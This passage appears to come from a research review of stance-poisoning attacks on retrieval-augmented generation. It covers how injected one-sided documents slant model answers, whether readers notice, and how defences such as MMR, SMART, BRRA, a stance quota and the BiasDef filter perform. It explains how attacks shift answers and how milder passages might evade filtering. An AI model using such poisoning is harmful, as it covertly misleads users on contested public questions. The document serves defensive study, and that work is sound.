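Gong and colleagues count the last two rows as successful concealment, and by that measure more than 85 percent of the judgements missed the attack. But the same figures show that about three quarters of the students suspected manipulation in the answers on Biden, and nearly half in those on James. Some who named another person or issue may have been right about the answers they read, since the attack deliberately slanted answers on related subjects.

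Unlike ordinary users, these students knew they were looking for manipulation. No students did the same task with a clean system, so some of the suspicion may have been false alarms. Different students judged the answers and reported their opinions, so the study cannot show whether suspicion made people harder to persuade.

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on one-sidedness in news. Language models rewrote an article about American emergency managers who were preparing for disasters without counting on FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The four versions were either calm or emotional and either balanced or one-sided. The calm one-sided version left out opposing views and is the closest match to a one-sided document. The researchers recruited 180 Americans online to read the rewrites, 45 for each version, and another 45 to read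 the original. Readers rated the article on three seven-point scales.

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Calm, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Calm, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

Leaving out one side made almost no difference to how readers judged the calm article. The one-sided version's bias rating was 0.22 points higher than the balanced version's and its trust rating was 0.07 lower, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Readers rated the emotional article that presented both sides as the most biased. Khatiwada and colleagues connect this with the hostile media effect, in which committed readers see even balanced coverage as biased against them.

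After the first ratings, the researchers told participants that a language model had altered the article, showed them the original and asked them to rate the altered version again. The calm one-sided version received 4.96 for bias, slightly less than before, so access to the missing material did not lead readers to judge the article as more biased.

The one-sided versions may not have been very one-sided, so the study doesn't establish that people can't detect one-sidedness. Khatiwada and colleagues had software label each sentence as for, neutral or against, and measured how evenly the labels were spread. On their scale, 0 means that every sentence has the same label, and about 1.58 means an equal three-way split. The calm balanced article scored 1.40 and the calm one-sided one 1.30, so the two were almost equally mixed by this measure.

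Readers also rated every version well above the midpoint for bias, imbalance and trustworthiness, which suggests that many of them chose high numbers regardless of the question. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. It is also hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere, because the study used only one article on one subject.

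Khatiwada and colleagues asked readers what they thought of the article, but not whether it had changed their views on disaster policy. Their results suggest that calm one-sided text may not look suspicious to readers. It would be a mistake to combine these results with the students' changed opinions to estimate how many people an attack would persuade without their noticing, because the texts, subjects and questions were different.

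### Documents written by people

Language models wrote the injected documents in both main studies of answers. Existing articles by human authors might have a weaker effect, or possibly a stronger one.

One reason to expect a weaker effect from human-written articles is that the retriever might pass fewer of them to the generator. Wu and Saxena cite earlier research in which retrievers tended to favour text written by language models. If that also happened in the ProCon experiment, it would help to explain why the retriever picked nearly twice as many injected supporting documents as chance would predict.

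Yang and colleagues' model-written documents were also unusually uniform in length, ranging from 45 to 82 words, while the human-written ProCon texts ran to as many as 361. The median was 66 words in both groups. A short text devoted to one argument is easy to match to a question and to summarise. A newspaper column may be harder to match and summarise because it can include a long anecdote, concede a point to the other side and change the subject.

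Human-written articles have advantages too. They may contain original reporting, a named expert or a memorable case, and a model might give these more weight than a tidy summary of familiar points. An attacker could also choose from thousands of published articles the ones that best suit the question. The BadRAG experiments cannot settle this because they used altered extracts instead of whole articles.

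Yang and colleagues list human-written slanted text among the things still to test, along with other languages, retrievers and sources of questions. They could make a first attempt with their own collection by removing some of the ProCon documents from both sides of each topic, then measuring the answers before and after putting back only those from one side. The added documents would all be existing texts by human authors, so a language model's style could not explain a shift in the answers.

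## Does diversifying or balancing the documents undo the effect?

An operator can counter one-sided documents by changing which retrieved documents reach the generator. Choosing documents that differ in content removes part of the slant, and reserving a quota of places for each side removes most of it. But giving each side equal places can mislead readers when the evidence favours one side, and the quota's developers tested it only on contested questions.

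### Choosing documents that differ in content

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) to reduce repetition in search results. MMR picks documents one at a time. At each step, it gives every remaining candidate d a score:

score(d) = λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

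The first part raises the score of document d the more similar it is to the question q. The second part lowers the score based on d's similarity to s, the already selected document it most resembles. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 ranks documents by relevance alone. Both main studies of stance poisoning use a λ of 0.5.

Suppose a system has to choose three documents about the car ban from A, B, C, F and G. F is closest to the question, with a similarity of 0.86, so MMR picks it first. The table uses invented similarities between documents to show how MMR chooses the other two from the remaining four.

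| Document | Subject | Stance | Similarity to question | Similarity to F | Similarity to C | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lungs | For | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| B | Disabled visitors | Against | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| C | Parking land | For | 0.80 | 0.58 | – | 0.110 | – |
| G | Collisions | For | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

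B's score for second place, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.82 − 0.5 × 0.66, or 0.08. MMR selects C second and G third. The three selected documents cover noise, land and collisions, so they hardly repeat each other, but all favour the ban. B would have come second if its similarity to F had been 0.55, because its score would then have been 0.135. MMR can therefore include both sides, but only if their documents happen to have different enough embeddings.

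Diversifying or balancing the documents often doesn't undo the effect. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) points out that documents with opposing views on a topic may use similar vocabulary and lie close together, while documents on the same side can be quite different from each other. Yang and colleagues measured how similar each of their injected documents was to its nearest neighbour among the other injected ones. The median similarity was 0.798, compared with 0.772 for the human-written ProCon documents, and no two injected documents were near-duplicates.

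MMR is much better at removing copies. A reworded version of F with a similarity of 0.86 to the question and 0.97 to F would score −0.055 and rank last.

### SMART and BRRA

*SMART-RAG* (Li, Hu and Wan, 2024) describes SMART, a reranker that favours relevant, dissimilar passages and penalises contradictions. A separate model estimates how likely each pair of passages is to conflict, and SMART lowers the similarity scores of only the pairs that do not. At one setting used in the paper, a similarity of 0.70 falls to 0.31 for two compatible passages but stays at 0.70 for two that flatly contradict each other. The contradictory pair then counts as more repetitive, so SMART is less likely to select both passages. This may help with a factual question, but on a contested question it could exclude one side of the argument.

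Wu and Saxena also tested a defence they call BRRA, which comes from *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues use that name for the attack they were trying to stop. The defence adds random noise to the question's embedding to create several variants, retrieves documents for each, and prefers documents that appear often and rank highly. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a document tuned to one particular embedding would not rank well for all the variants. An ordinary one-sided document is not tuned this way, so it could rank well for most of them.

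Wu and Saxena explain BRRA's weakness differently. They argue that random noise barely changes the direction of an embedding with hundreds of numbers, so the variants keep a similarity above 0.9 to the original question and retrieve much the same documents. But they also report using noise as large as the embedding, which would reduce the similarity to about 0.71 because random noise would be nearly at right angles to the embedding. Their explanation therefore doesn't fit the noise level they used.

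### Fewer injected passages, but much of the slant

When Wu and Saxena injected five or ten passages per question, the three rerankers cut the injected passages' share of the top five almost fivefold compared with no defence, but that share was still more than 19 percent.

The rerankers also excluded useful pages. The table shows how many relevant genuine pages each system lost, compared with an undefended system not under attack. The ranges cover injections of one, five and ten passages.

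| Method | Relevant genuine pages lost | Injected passages per relevant genuine page, worst case | Slant left in the answers, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15–98% | 98 | 100% |
| MMR | 47–65% | 0.85 | About 68% |
| SMART | 42–65% | 0.86 | About 60% |
| BRRA | 22–98% | 20 | About 95% |

MMR and SMART lost the highest share of relevant pages under the smallest attack, while the undefended system lost the highest share under the largest. With one injected passage, MMR lost 65 percent of the relevant pages and the undefended system lost 15 percent. With ten, MMR lost 47 percent and the undefended system lost 98 percent. An operator who uses MMR therefore gives up many relevant pages in return for protection against large attacks.

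The last column is an average over the three injection sizes, calculated from the factors by which BiasDef, Wu and Saxena's filter, outperformed each method. MMR reduced the slant of the answers by only about a third, although it removed most of the injected passages in the larger attacks. SMART did slightly better, so its penalty for contradiction did no obvious harm. The penalty may seldom have applied, because documents on opposite sides of a public question often make different points instead of contradicting each other directly.

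Selecting text for diversity can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues had a small Llama 3 model answer from selected sentences. On Natural Questions, the model gave the exact answer to 25.1 percent of questions when they chose sentences by relevance alone, but to 20.4 percent when they used maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which penalizes sentences similar to those already chosen. On a fact-checking test, accuracy fell from 91.1 to 78.2 percent. SMART, another selection method, scored slightly higher than relevance alone on both tests.

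### Reserving places for each side

Yang and colleagues built the Stance-Balancing Middleware, a program that runs between the retriever and the generator and selects documents by stance. It consists of a stance classifier, a quota for each stance and an extra instruction to the generator.

The classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, labels each retrieved document as for, against or neutral. Yang and colleagues trained it on the ProCon documents and 420 neutral Wikipedia texts, and tested it only on topics that were not in its training data. They also trained it on an encyclopaedia-style paraphrase of every document, which should make it less likely to label a document neutral just because its style is dry.

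The classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 0.889 out of 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, and an F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the documents that deserve the label and rarely gives it to others. The F1 score was 0.973 for neutral documents, 0.856 for supporting ones and 0.848 for opposing ones. Most of the errors confused support with opposition, which is the most damaging mistake for a system that counts the documents on each side. The classifier may also be less accurate on documents from other sources, because the supporting and opposing documents in its training and test data all came from ProCon.

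The quota reserves two places for supporting documents, two for opposing documents and one for a neutral document. The middleware fills them by these rules:

1. Go through the 20 highest-ranked documents and take the best-ranked ones of each stance until its places are full.
2. If any places remain empty, look for documents of the missing stance as far down as rank 50.
3. If there are still fewer than five documents, fill the remaining places by rank, whatever the stance.

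In the car-ban example, the knowledge base contains the original documents A to E and the injected documents F and G. Their order by similarity to the question is F, A, G, B, C, D, E. F and A fill the two places for the ban, B and E the two against it, and D the neutral one. G and C are left out even though they rank higher than D and E. The generator again receives a two-two-one set, and its answer can mention the tradespeople and milder restrictions that had disappeared.

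The middleware has not identified an attack. The set still includes F and leaves out C, a genuine document about parking land. The quota limits the space given to the attacker's side, but the attacker may still influence which arguments represent that side.

Documents with the same label can also differ in strength. A set with two forceful documents for a ban and two hesitant ones against it still meets a quota of two per side. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* makes a related criticism of benchmarks that check only whether a viewpoint is present, because they don't measure how intensely people hold it or which groups hold it.

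The instruction partly addresses this problem by including a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and that some may be longer or more forceful than others. The generator is also asked to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and reflect any genuine disagreement.

### What the quota and the instruction each contribute

Yang and colleagues tested the full method at all four poisoning shares, with injected documents on either side. It brought the average stance score closer to 0 by 0.106 to 0.350. In the six tests with shares of 11.9 percent or more, reductions this large would have been very unlikely if the method had no effect (p ≤ 0.009 after correcting for running eight tests).

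The two tests at a share of 6.4 percent provide weak evidence (adjusted p = 0.176). The attack had moved the scores only to +0.115 and −0.129, so there was little slant to remove, and random variation could hide the improvement.

To separate the effects of the quota and the instruction, the researchers also tested each alone at the two highest shares.

| Injected documents | Poisoning share | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
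|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the reduction in slant came from the quota. The instruction alone left about two thirds of the slant at the highest share of supporting documents and almost all of it when the documents were opposing. The generator had to answer only from the documents it received, so telling it to be fair could not supply arguments missing from them.

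When the researchers added the instruction to the quota, the score fell in all four rows, whichever side the attacker had taken. The instruction may therefore make answers less favourable to the position in general, as well as more balanced. With opposing documents at the highest share, the quota alone had already undone the attack, giving a score of +0.038, almost the same as the clean system's +0.043. Adding the instruction only moved the score closer to 0.

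The full method also worked with four other generators at the highest share. With supporting documents, it reduced their scores from between +0.318 and +0.495 to between +0.045 and +0.063. With opposing documents, none of the four had a clear slant left. The improvement was unclear only for Gemma, because the opposing documents had barely moved its answers.

These four models probably scored near 0 because they mostly gave neutral answers rather than an even mix of yes and no. Their confidence intervals were about 40 to 70 percent narrower with the full method than without a defence, and intervals are narrower when most answers have the same label. A neutral answer seems appropriate for a question such as the car ban, but some users may find it less helpful than a recommendation.

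### Quality, speed and errors

The method did not make answers worse when there was no attack. Coverage of the relevant arguments improved, as described in the section on measuring one-sidedness. GPT-5.4's average relevance rating also rose, from 4.72 to 4.88 out of 5. Its ratings for accuracy and source support fell by less than 0.04 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Two human annotators rated 50 pairs of answers and gave the full method slightly higher averages on all four measures. But this comparison used only contested questions, so it doesn't show whether the method would harm answers to factual ones.

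The middleware adds little delay if the operator has a graphics processor. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on one, about 1.5 percent of the 5.9 seconds that Claude Opus 4.8 typically took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor, it took nearly a second, or about 16 percent. Classifying all 50 documents on an ordinary processor takes 3.8 seconds. Unlike RobustRAG, the middleware requires no extra calls to the generator.

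Ten of the 420 cases missed the quota because the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50. All ten were about over-the-counter birth control or standardised testing. In one of the birth-control cases, the last rule filled the empty place with a third supporting document, which created the three-to-two set of genuine documents that produced a supportive answer.

Classification errors were much more common. At the highest share, at least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label in 30.5 percent of questions with supporting injections and 23.3 percent with opposing ones. In the worst example, the question about electronic voting machines, two supporting documents that attacked online voting filled places reserved for opposing documents, and the generator received four injected documents instead of the three it would have without a defence.

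Labelling errors did not ruin the average result. With the full method, questions with and without errors scored similarly, but with the quota alone, answers to questions with errors leaned more clearly towards the attacker's side when the injected documents were opposing.

### Why the number of injected documents is a poor guide

Yang and colleagues also compared the quota with MMR and with a random choice of five documents from the top 20. They left out the extra instruction, so the comparison measures only the effect of document selection. All figures are for the highest poisoning share.

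| Method | Injected documents among the five: supporting | Injected documents among the five: opposing | Score: supporting | Score: opposing | Distance between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.743 | 1.424 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| Random choice | 1.267 | 1.152 | +0.330 | −0.234 | 0.56 |
| MMR | 1.048 | 0.900 | +0.197 | −0.148 | 0.35 |
| Quota | 1.181 | 0.986 | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.12 |

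With opposing documents, MMR let in fewer injected documents than the quota did, averaging 0.900 against 0.986. But its answers were more slanted, scoring −0.148 against +0.038, a statistically clear difference.

The likely reason is that the other four documents also affect the answer. Suppose one of the five is an injected document against a car ban. MMR could select two more documents against the ban, one in favour and one neutral, because all five cover different subjects. The generator would receive three documents against the ban and one for it, although the attacker supplied only one of the three. The quota allows at most two against, if the labels are correct and the middleware finds enough documents of all three stances.

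The published counts cover only injected documents, so they do not show how many genuine documents MMR chose on each side. The quota also had an advantage unrelated to balance, because it could search to rank 50, while MMR had to choose from the top 20. In the examples Yang and colleagues describe, the quota rarely needed the wider search to find both sides, but they do not report how often it did overall.

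With supporting documents, the quota's advantage over MMR was small and could have been due to chance. The last column helps to explain this. Both of the quota's scores are positive, so its answers seem to lean slightly in favour regardless of the attack. This makes the quota look worse with supporting documents and better with opposing ones. A constant lean does not affect the distance between the scores. By that measure, MMR removed about half of the attack's effect and the quota removed more than four fifths.

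An operator who only counts the suspicious documents that reach the generator could therefore choose the less effective defence. Wu and Saxena's results support the same conclusion, because their rerankers reduced the number of injected passages much more than they reduced the slant.

### When equal places mislead

Giving both sides equal space can be unfair. In journalism, this mistake is called false balance. If a programme gives equal airtime to a scientist who shares the view of nearly everyone in her field and to one of the few dissenters, viewers may conclude that experts are evenly divided, even if everything both guests say is accurate.

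A quota can create the same impression. Suppose someone asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, and nobody has attacked the knowledge base. Of the top 20 documents, 16 report trials and monitoring that found the vaccine safe, three discuss reports of fatigue or other concerns, and one is neutral. The quota selects two that found the vaccine safe, two that raise concerns, and the neutral one. Among the documents that take a side, the share raising concerns rises from 16 percent in the top 20 to half in the selected set.

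The defence itself could then produce an answer like the slanted one in Wu and Saxena's table of attacks, which focuses on possible side effects. If the top 20 contained no documents that raised concerns, the middleware would search for them down to rank 50.

The quota limits injected documents to the two places reserved for their side, as long as the classifier labels them correctly and the other places can be filled. But when that side has little genuine material, the quota also keeps those two places open for an attacker to fill. On the vaccine question, a few accurate documents about side effects could take both, no matter how many documents reported reassuring trials.

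Yang and colleagues designed the quota for contested questions, not for questions about vaccine safety. They define contested questions as those with no universally accepted answer and with evidence for more than one position. For such questions, giving each position equal places is reasonable, and the test results support it. Even the basic prompt given to the generator in their experiments described the question as a contested public-policy question, so the researchers had decided it was contested before the system retrieved anything.

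In a working system, someone has to decide which questions are contested, and this can be difficult even for experts. In their table, Wu and Saxena present the vaccine's safety as established, but they later list "vaccine safety" among "genuinely contested" questions. They might have meant that the public disagrees about it, which is true, but that does not show that the evidence is evenly divided.

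Some questions combine settled facts with disputed values. Wu and Saxena write that a balanced answer on stricter carbon regulations is a matter of perspective, but the clean answer in their table is that the scientific consensus supports such regulations. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the climate, but whether a particular rule is worth its cost also depends on how people value jobs, prices and future harm. Two documents for regulation and two against could be a fair basis for discussing the costs, but would be misleading if the opposing documents disputed the warming.

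The operator could use a language model to classify each question as contested or not. This would work at scale, but the model might mistake public controversy for scientific doubt, as a reader might. Basing the classification on the retrieved documents would be riskier, because an attacker could make a settled question look disputed by adding documents on the losing side.

A human-reviewed list of topics would be harder to manipulate. Yang and colleagues relied on this kind of judgement when they took their topics from a public list of controversial issues. An operator could apply the quota only to listed topics and use ordinary retrieval for everything else. If the reviewers missed a contested topic, it would remain unprotected, as it is now. If they wrongly listed a settled medical question, the quota could produce a misleading answer even without an attack.

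Such a list would lag behind new disputes, which is its main weakness. A knowledge base may hold only a few documents on a proposal a city announced last week, so even a small number of injected ones could make up a large share of what the system finds.

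## Can a filter single out the injected documents?

A filter can find most injected documents if they all lean the same way and are more relevant to the question than the genuine ones. BiasDef, which Wu and Saxena built to counter stance poisoning, looks for this combination. It is meant to discard the attacker's documents rather than limit how much space each side gets, as a quota does, but it also discards honest documents that fit the same pattern.

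### Relevant and slanted

An injected document must be both relevant and slanted to shift an answer, but neither property is suspicious by itself. The most relevant document is usually the one an operator most wants to keep, and honest writers with strong views also write about contested questions. BiasDef therefore looks for a group of top-ranked documents whose stances differ from those of lower-ranked documents.

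BiasDef filters documents between the retriever and the generator. The retriever supplies 20 candidates instead of five, and BiasDef gives each a polarization score, the measure of stance computed from its embedding. It then ranks the candidates by similarity to the question, compares every way to cut the ranked list in two, and chooses the cut where the polarization scores on the two sides differ most. It drops the documents above that cut and passes the five most relevant of the rest to the generator.

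To compare the two sides, BiasDef uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In its simplest form, it sorts the scores into bins, such as negative and positive. If P(i) is the share of the less relevant documents in bin i, and Q(i) is the share of the more relevant ones, then:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence is 0 when both groups have the same share in every bin, and it grows as the shares differ more. An empty bin in the second group would cause a division by zero, so in practice the calculation adds a small amount to each bin.

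Suppose eight documents have these similarities and scores, and an attacker injected the last three:

| Similarity | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization score | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

A cut between 0.70 and 0.80 leaves three negative and two positive scores below it. Adding one to each count gives 4 and 3, or shares of 4/7 and 3/7. Above the cut are no negative scores and three positive ones, which become 1 and 4, or shares of 1/5 and 4/5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

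4/7 × log( (4/7) / (1/5) ) + 3/7 × log( (3/7) / (4/5) ) ≈ 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33

The same calculation for every possible cut gives:

| Cut between | Below the cut: negative, positive | Above the cut: negative, positive | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.62 | 1, 0 | 2, 5 | 0.23 |
| 0.62 and 0.65 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 and 0.68 | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 0.21 |
| 0.68 and 0.70 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0.06 |
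| 0.70 and 0.80 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 and 0.82 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.82 and 0.85 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0.03 |

The filter would choose the cut with a divergence of 0.33 and drop exactly the three injected documents. The wide gap in similarity between 0.70 and 0.80 doesn't affect the choice, because the calculation uses only the order of the documents and their scores.

### The car ban again

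The car-ban documents, of which F and G are injected, are harder to separate. In order of increasing similarity to the question, they are E, D, C, B, G, A and F, with scores of −0.4, 0, +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5. If we don't count the neutral document D, the largest divergence is 0.38, for a cut between B and G.

The filter would therefore drop both injected documents, G and F, but also A, the genuine document about exhaust fumes. The generator would receive one document for the ban, two against and one neutral, so an answer that had leaned towards the ban might now lean slightly against it.

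The result also depends on how we bin the documents. If we count neutral documents as a third bin, the largest divergence moves to the cut between D and C, and the filter would drop five of the seven documents, including one of the two against the ban. Twenty candidates give steadier results than seven, but twenty is still a small sample for comparing two distributions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, describes two steps for correcting a bad cut. One restores dropped documents, starting with those whose scores are closest to the kept group's, as long as each addition increases the divergence. This step would not restore document A, because it would have to restore G, which has a lower score, first, and that would reduce the divergence.

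To catch injected documents that the cut missed, the other step drops any remaining document whose embedding is close to the centre of the dropped group, after allowing for how much that group varies in each direction. Someone has to tune the distance threshold on test data. The variation is also hard to estimate, because the group may hold only a handful of documents and each embedding has hundreds of numbers.

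### What the theorems guarantee

One of the three theorems Wu and Saxena prove about the method covers the ideal case, in which every injected document is more relevant than every genuine one and the two groups have different score distributions. The divergence is then largest exactly at the boundary between the groups, so the filter drops all the injected documents and keeps all the genuine ones.

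The proof works because moving the cut away from the boundary in either direction makes the two groups more alike, which lowers the divergence between them. A lower cut adds genuine documents to the injected ones, and a higher cut adds injected documents to the genuine ones.

This argument rests on the assumption that the genuine documents have the same mix of stances at every level of relevance. If the most relevant genuine documents lean one way and the rest lean the other, the largest divergence may fall in the middle of the genuine group.

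The ideal case also assumes that the filter knows the true distributions. A further theorem shows that if the filter estimates them from n documents, the likely distance between its chosen cut and the true boundary shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). The filter's two error rates, the share of kept documents that are injected and the share of dropped documents that are genuine, shrink with that distance.

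The error shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about 5.7 times as many documents, so a filter with 20 candidates would need about 113 to halve its error. The theorem also includes an unspecified constant, so it gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not the size of the error with 20 documents.

The last theorem covers overlap, where some genuine documents are as relevant as the injected ones. More data cannot remove the resulting errors. Suppose there are 15 genuine and five injected documents, and the filter misclassifies a fifth of each group. It drops four injected documents and three genuine ones. Only one of the 13 documents it keeps is injected, but three of the seven it drops are genuine.

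The theorem bounds both kinds of error by how much the two groups overlap in relevance. Errors can exceed that bound if the filter's cutoff is not near the point where the groups' similarity curves cross.

### Results under attack

In Wu and Saxena's latest tests, BiasDef reduced the slant of the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6 compared with no defence. The filter removed every injected passage from the top five for more than 70 percent of the questions. It added about 465 milliseconds per question, while the models took several seconds to write an answer.

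In the earlier version's tests with five or ten injected passages, BiasDef also raised the share of the top five places filled by relevant genuine pages from 1–7 percent to 40–42 percent. With a single injected passage, it removed most of the attacker's text, but the share of relevant pages was slightly lower than without the filter, at 50 percent compared with 54.

When the filter fails, it seems to fail badly. In the same version, injected passages took up an average of 14 to 16 percent of the top five places after five or ten injections, and the latest version's average is closer to a fifth. In the earlier version, the filter fully cleaned about 73 percent of questions. If that also holds for the larger attacks, injected passages must have filled more than half the places, on average, for the remaining questions. We would expect this from a method that relies on one cut, because a cut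 in the wrong place can let the whole group through.

The earlier version also reports how often individual passages got past the filter. It gives separate results for passages that were both more relevant and more slanted than the genuine ones, and for passages that lacked one or both of these properties.

| Passages injected per question | Relevant and slanted: share that got through | Others: share that got through |
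|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–29% | 86–93% |
| 5 | 19–20% | 60–67% |
| 10 | 9–11% | 31–32% |

The two numbers in each range are for the two directions of slant. Passages that did not fit the pattern were about three times as likely to get through. Many of them may have done little harm, since less relevant or less slanted passages influence the answer less. In that version, slant fell least on the Reddit dialogues, by a factor of 2.7. The pattern may also explain this, since at most half of the passages injected there were both relevant and slanted.

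The filter also missed an injected passage more often when it was the only one than when there were ten. One document is too few to show up clearly as a separate distribution, so the filter is weakest against small attacks. Small attacks also move answers least, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, one or two injected documents in the top five could be enough to shift answers clearly on average.

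### Honest documents that fit the pattern

BiasDef removes useful documents even when nobody has attacked the knowledge base. Relevant genuine pages filled 64 percent of the top five places without the filter and 56 percent with it. This loss is modest compared with that from rerankers that select for diversity, which reduced the figure to 34 or 35 percent in the earlier version's tests.

The first example shows how the loss occurs. Suppose the attacker had added nothing, leaving only the five genuine documents. Their scores alternate between negative and positive, and no cut produces a divergence above 0.06. But the cut with the largest divergence lies just below the most relevant document, so a filter that always cuts where the divergence is largest would remove that document. The filter could leave the list alone when the divergence is below some minimum, but an operator would have to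 choose that minimum, and a higher one would let more weak attacks through.

Honest documents that agree with each other are at greater risk of being discarded. On the HPV vaccine question, the most relevant documents might all be trial reports that find the vaccine safe. The less relevant ones might be news stories about parents' worries and pages on vaccines in general, with mixed stances. BiasDef looks for a highly relevant group that leans one way above a less relevant group that doesn't, so it could discard the trial reports and pass on the news stories.

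The calculation cannot prevent this. If the eight documents in the first example had been three trial reports and five other pages, with the same similarities and scores, the filter would have dropped the trial reports. A quota would at least have kept two of them.

Retrieved documents can also share a slant for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) examined questions that hinted at the asker's politics, with no attacker involved. The retrieved documents tended to lean the same way as the asker. On questions from Reddit, the difference between the results for right-leaning and left-leaning askers grew when the researchers counted only articles that passed a stricter relevance test.

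That result is only indirect evidence against BiasDef, because it compares different askers rather than the top and bottom of one ranking. But it shows that relevance and slant can be correlated even in documents that no attacker planted. If a conservative's question brings up several conservative articles first, a filter could wrongly flag them as an attack. A search for attackers isn't suited to deciding whether an operator should want them all at the top.

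In the earlier version, when there was no attack, the answers were on average no less slanted with the filter than without it, ignoring the direction of the slant. Wu and Saxena take this as a sign that the filter doesn't remove many more genuine passages with strong views. But because the average ignores direction, it would also stay the same if the filter removed strong documents on one side and left equally strong ones on the other. Losing document A did this kind of damage in the car-ban example.

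### One score in three roles

Wu and Saxena used the polarization score at every stage of their experiment. Their simulated attacker used it to pick the most extreme of eight sample passages, then modeled the injected passages on that one. BiasDef uses it to decide what to drop, and the researchers then used it to measure how far the answers had moved.

Using the same score to choose the passages, filter them and measure the result favours the defence. If the score sometimes registers a difference in style or subject as a difference in stance, the attacker will choose passages that differ in those ways, the filter will find them, and the final measurement will count this as a success. All three stages would also miss any slant that the score cannot detect. The score agrees strongly with GPT-5.2's ratings, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

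Another problem is that the earlier version of BiasDef took its scale from the direction in which the candidates' own embeddings varied most, rather than from separate sample passages. When several injected passages closely resemble each other, that direction may run from the injected group to everything else. In the main test, the filter may therefore have partly been separating persuasive essays from encyclopaedia articles. Genuine newspaper columns would be harder to tell apart from injected essays.

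The number of injected passages the filter removed is more trustworthy than the change in slant, because the researchers knew which passages they had added and didn't need a score to count them. To measure slant, they could have had a judge label each answer's stance, as Yang and colleagues did. If the judge also found a 2.5- to 8.6-fold reduction in slant, the result would be much more convincing.

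### Would a milder attacker do better?

Wu and Saxena argue that the more slanted a passage is, the further it moves the answer, but the easier it is to separate from genuine passages. They conclude that an attacker who used milder passages would gain little.

The trade-off is real, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, which depends on how much slant remains after filtering. Suppose strong passages would move an answer by 0.20 and the filter removes 80 percent of that effect, leaving 0.04. Milder passages might move the answer by only 0.10, but if the filter removed half of that, 0.05 would remain. With other numbers, milder passages could leave less slant than strong ones. The theorems can't determine which happens, because they show that the filter makes more errors as the two groups' scores become more alike, but not how the answers change.

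The experiments don't show whether milder passages could get past the filter and still change the answers, because the injected passages all followed the most extreme samples. The table of passages that got through offers some evidence, but it combines mild passages with less relevant ones and doesn't report their effect on answers. A direct test would vary the strength of the slant with the filter running and measure the answers each time.

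The collection that Yang and colleagues used would be a hard test for BiasDef. They injected seven documents per topic, but on average these filled fewer than two of the five places. In the ideal case, where every injected document is more relevant than every genuine one, the injected documents would have filled all five. The two groups must therefore have overlapped considerably in relevance. The genuine ProCon texts also argue openly for one side or the other, so the injected ones probably would not have had unusual scores. The injected documents could be much harder for BiasDef to separate from the genuine ones here than in Wu and Saxena's data, where five injected passages took up more than 90 percent of the places.

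Yang and colleagues worked on the same threat independently, but they neither discuss BiasDef in their review of defences nor compare it with their quota. The results for BiasDef therefore still come only from its developers' own tests. Wu and Saxena have released their code and data, and they expect others to be able to reproduce the retrieval results exactly, although answer scores may vary with the model and hardware. Repeating the measurements with their injected passages, as they recommend, would check the calculations, but only passages from another source could show whether the filter works against an attacker its developers did not design.

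## Can the model check the documents and their sources itself?

A model can do some of this checking, but the methods that work well against false text have not been shown to work against accurate, one-sided text. Telling models to read critically did not stop them from following slanted documents. Warning them about a document's source worked much better in tests on mostly false text, but the researcher wrote those warnings, so the models did not have to judge the sources themselves.

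### Telling the model to be sceptical

An instruction to read critically is the easiest defence to add, since it takes only a few sentences in the prompt. Wu and Saxena gave their generators this instruction, but the injected passages still shifted the answers. They note that Topic-FlipRAG had also found the instruction ineffective.

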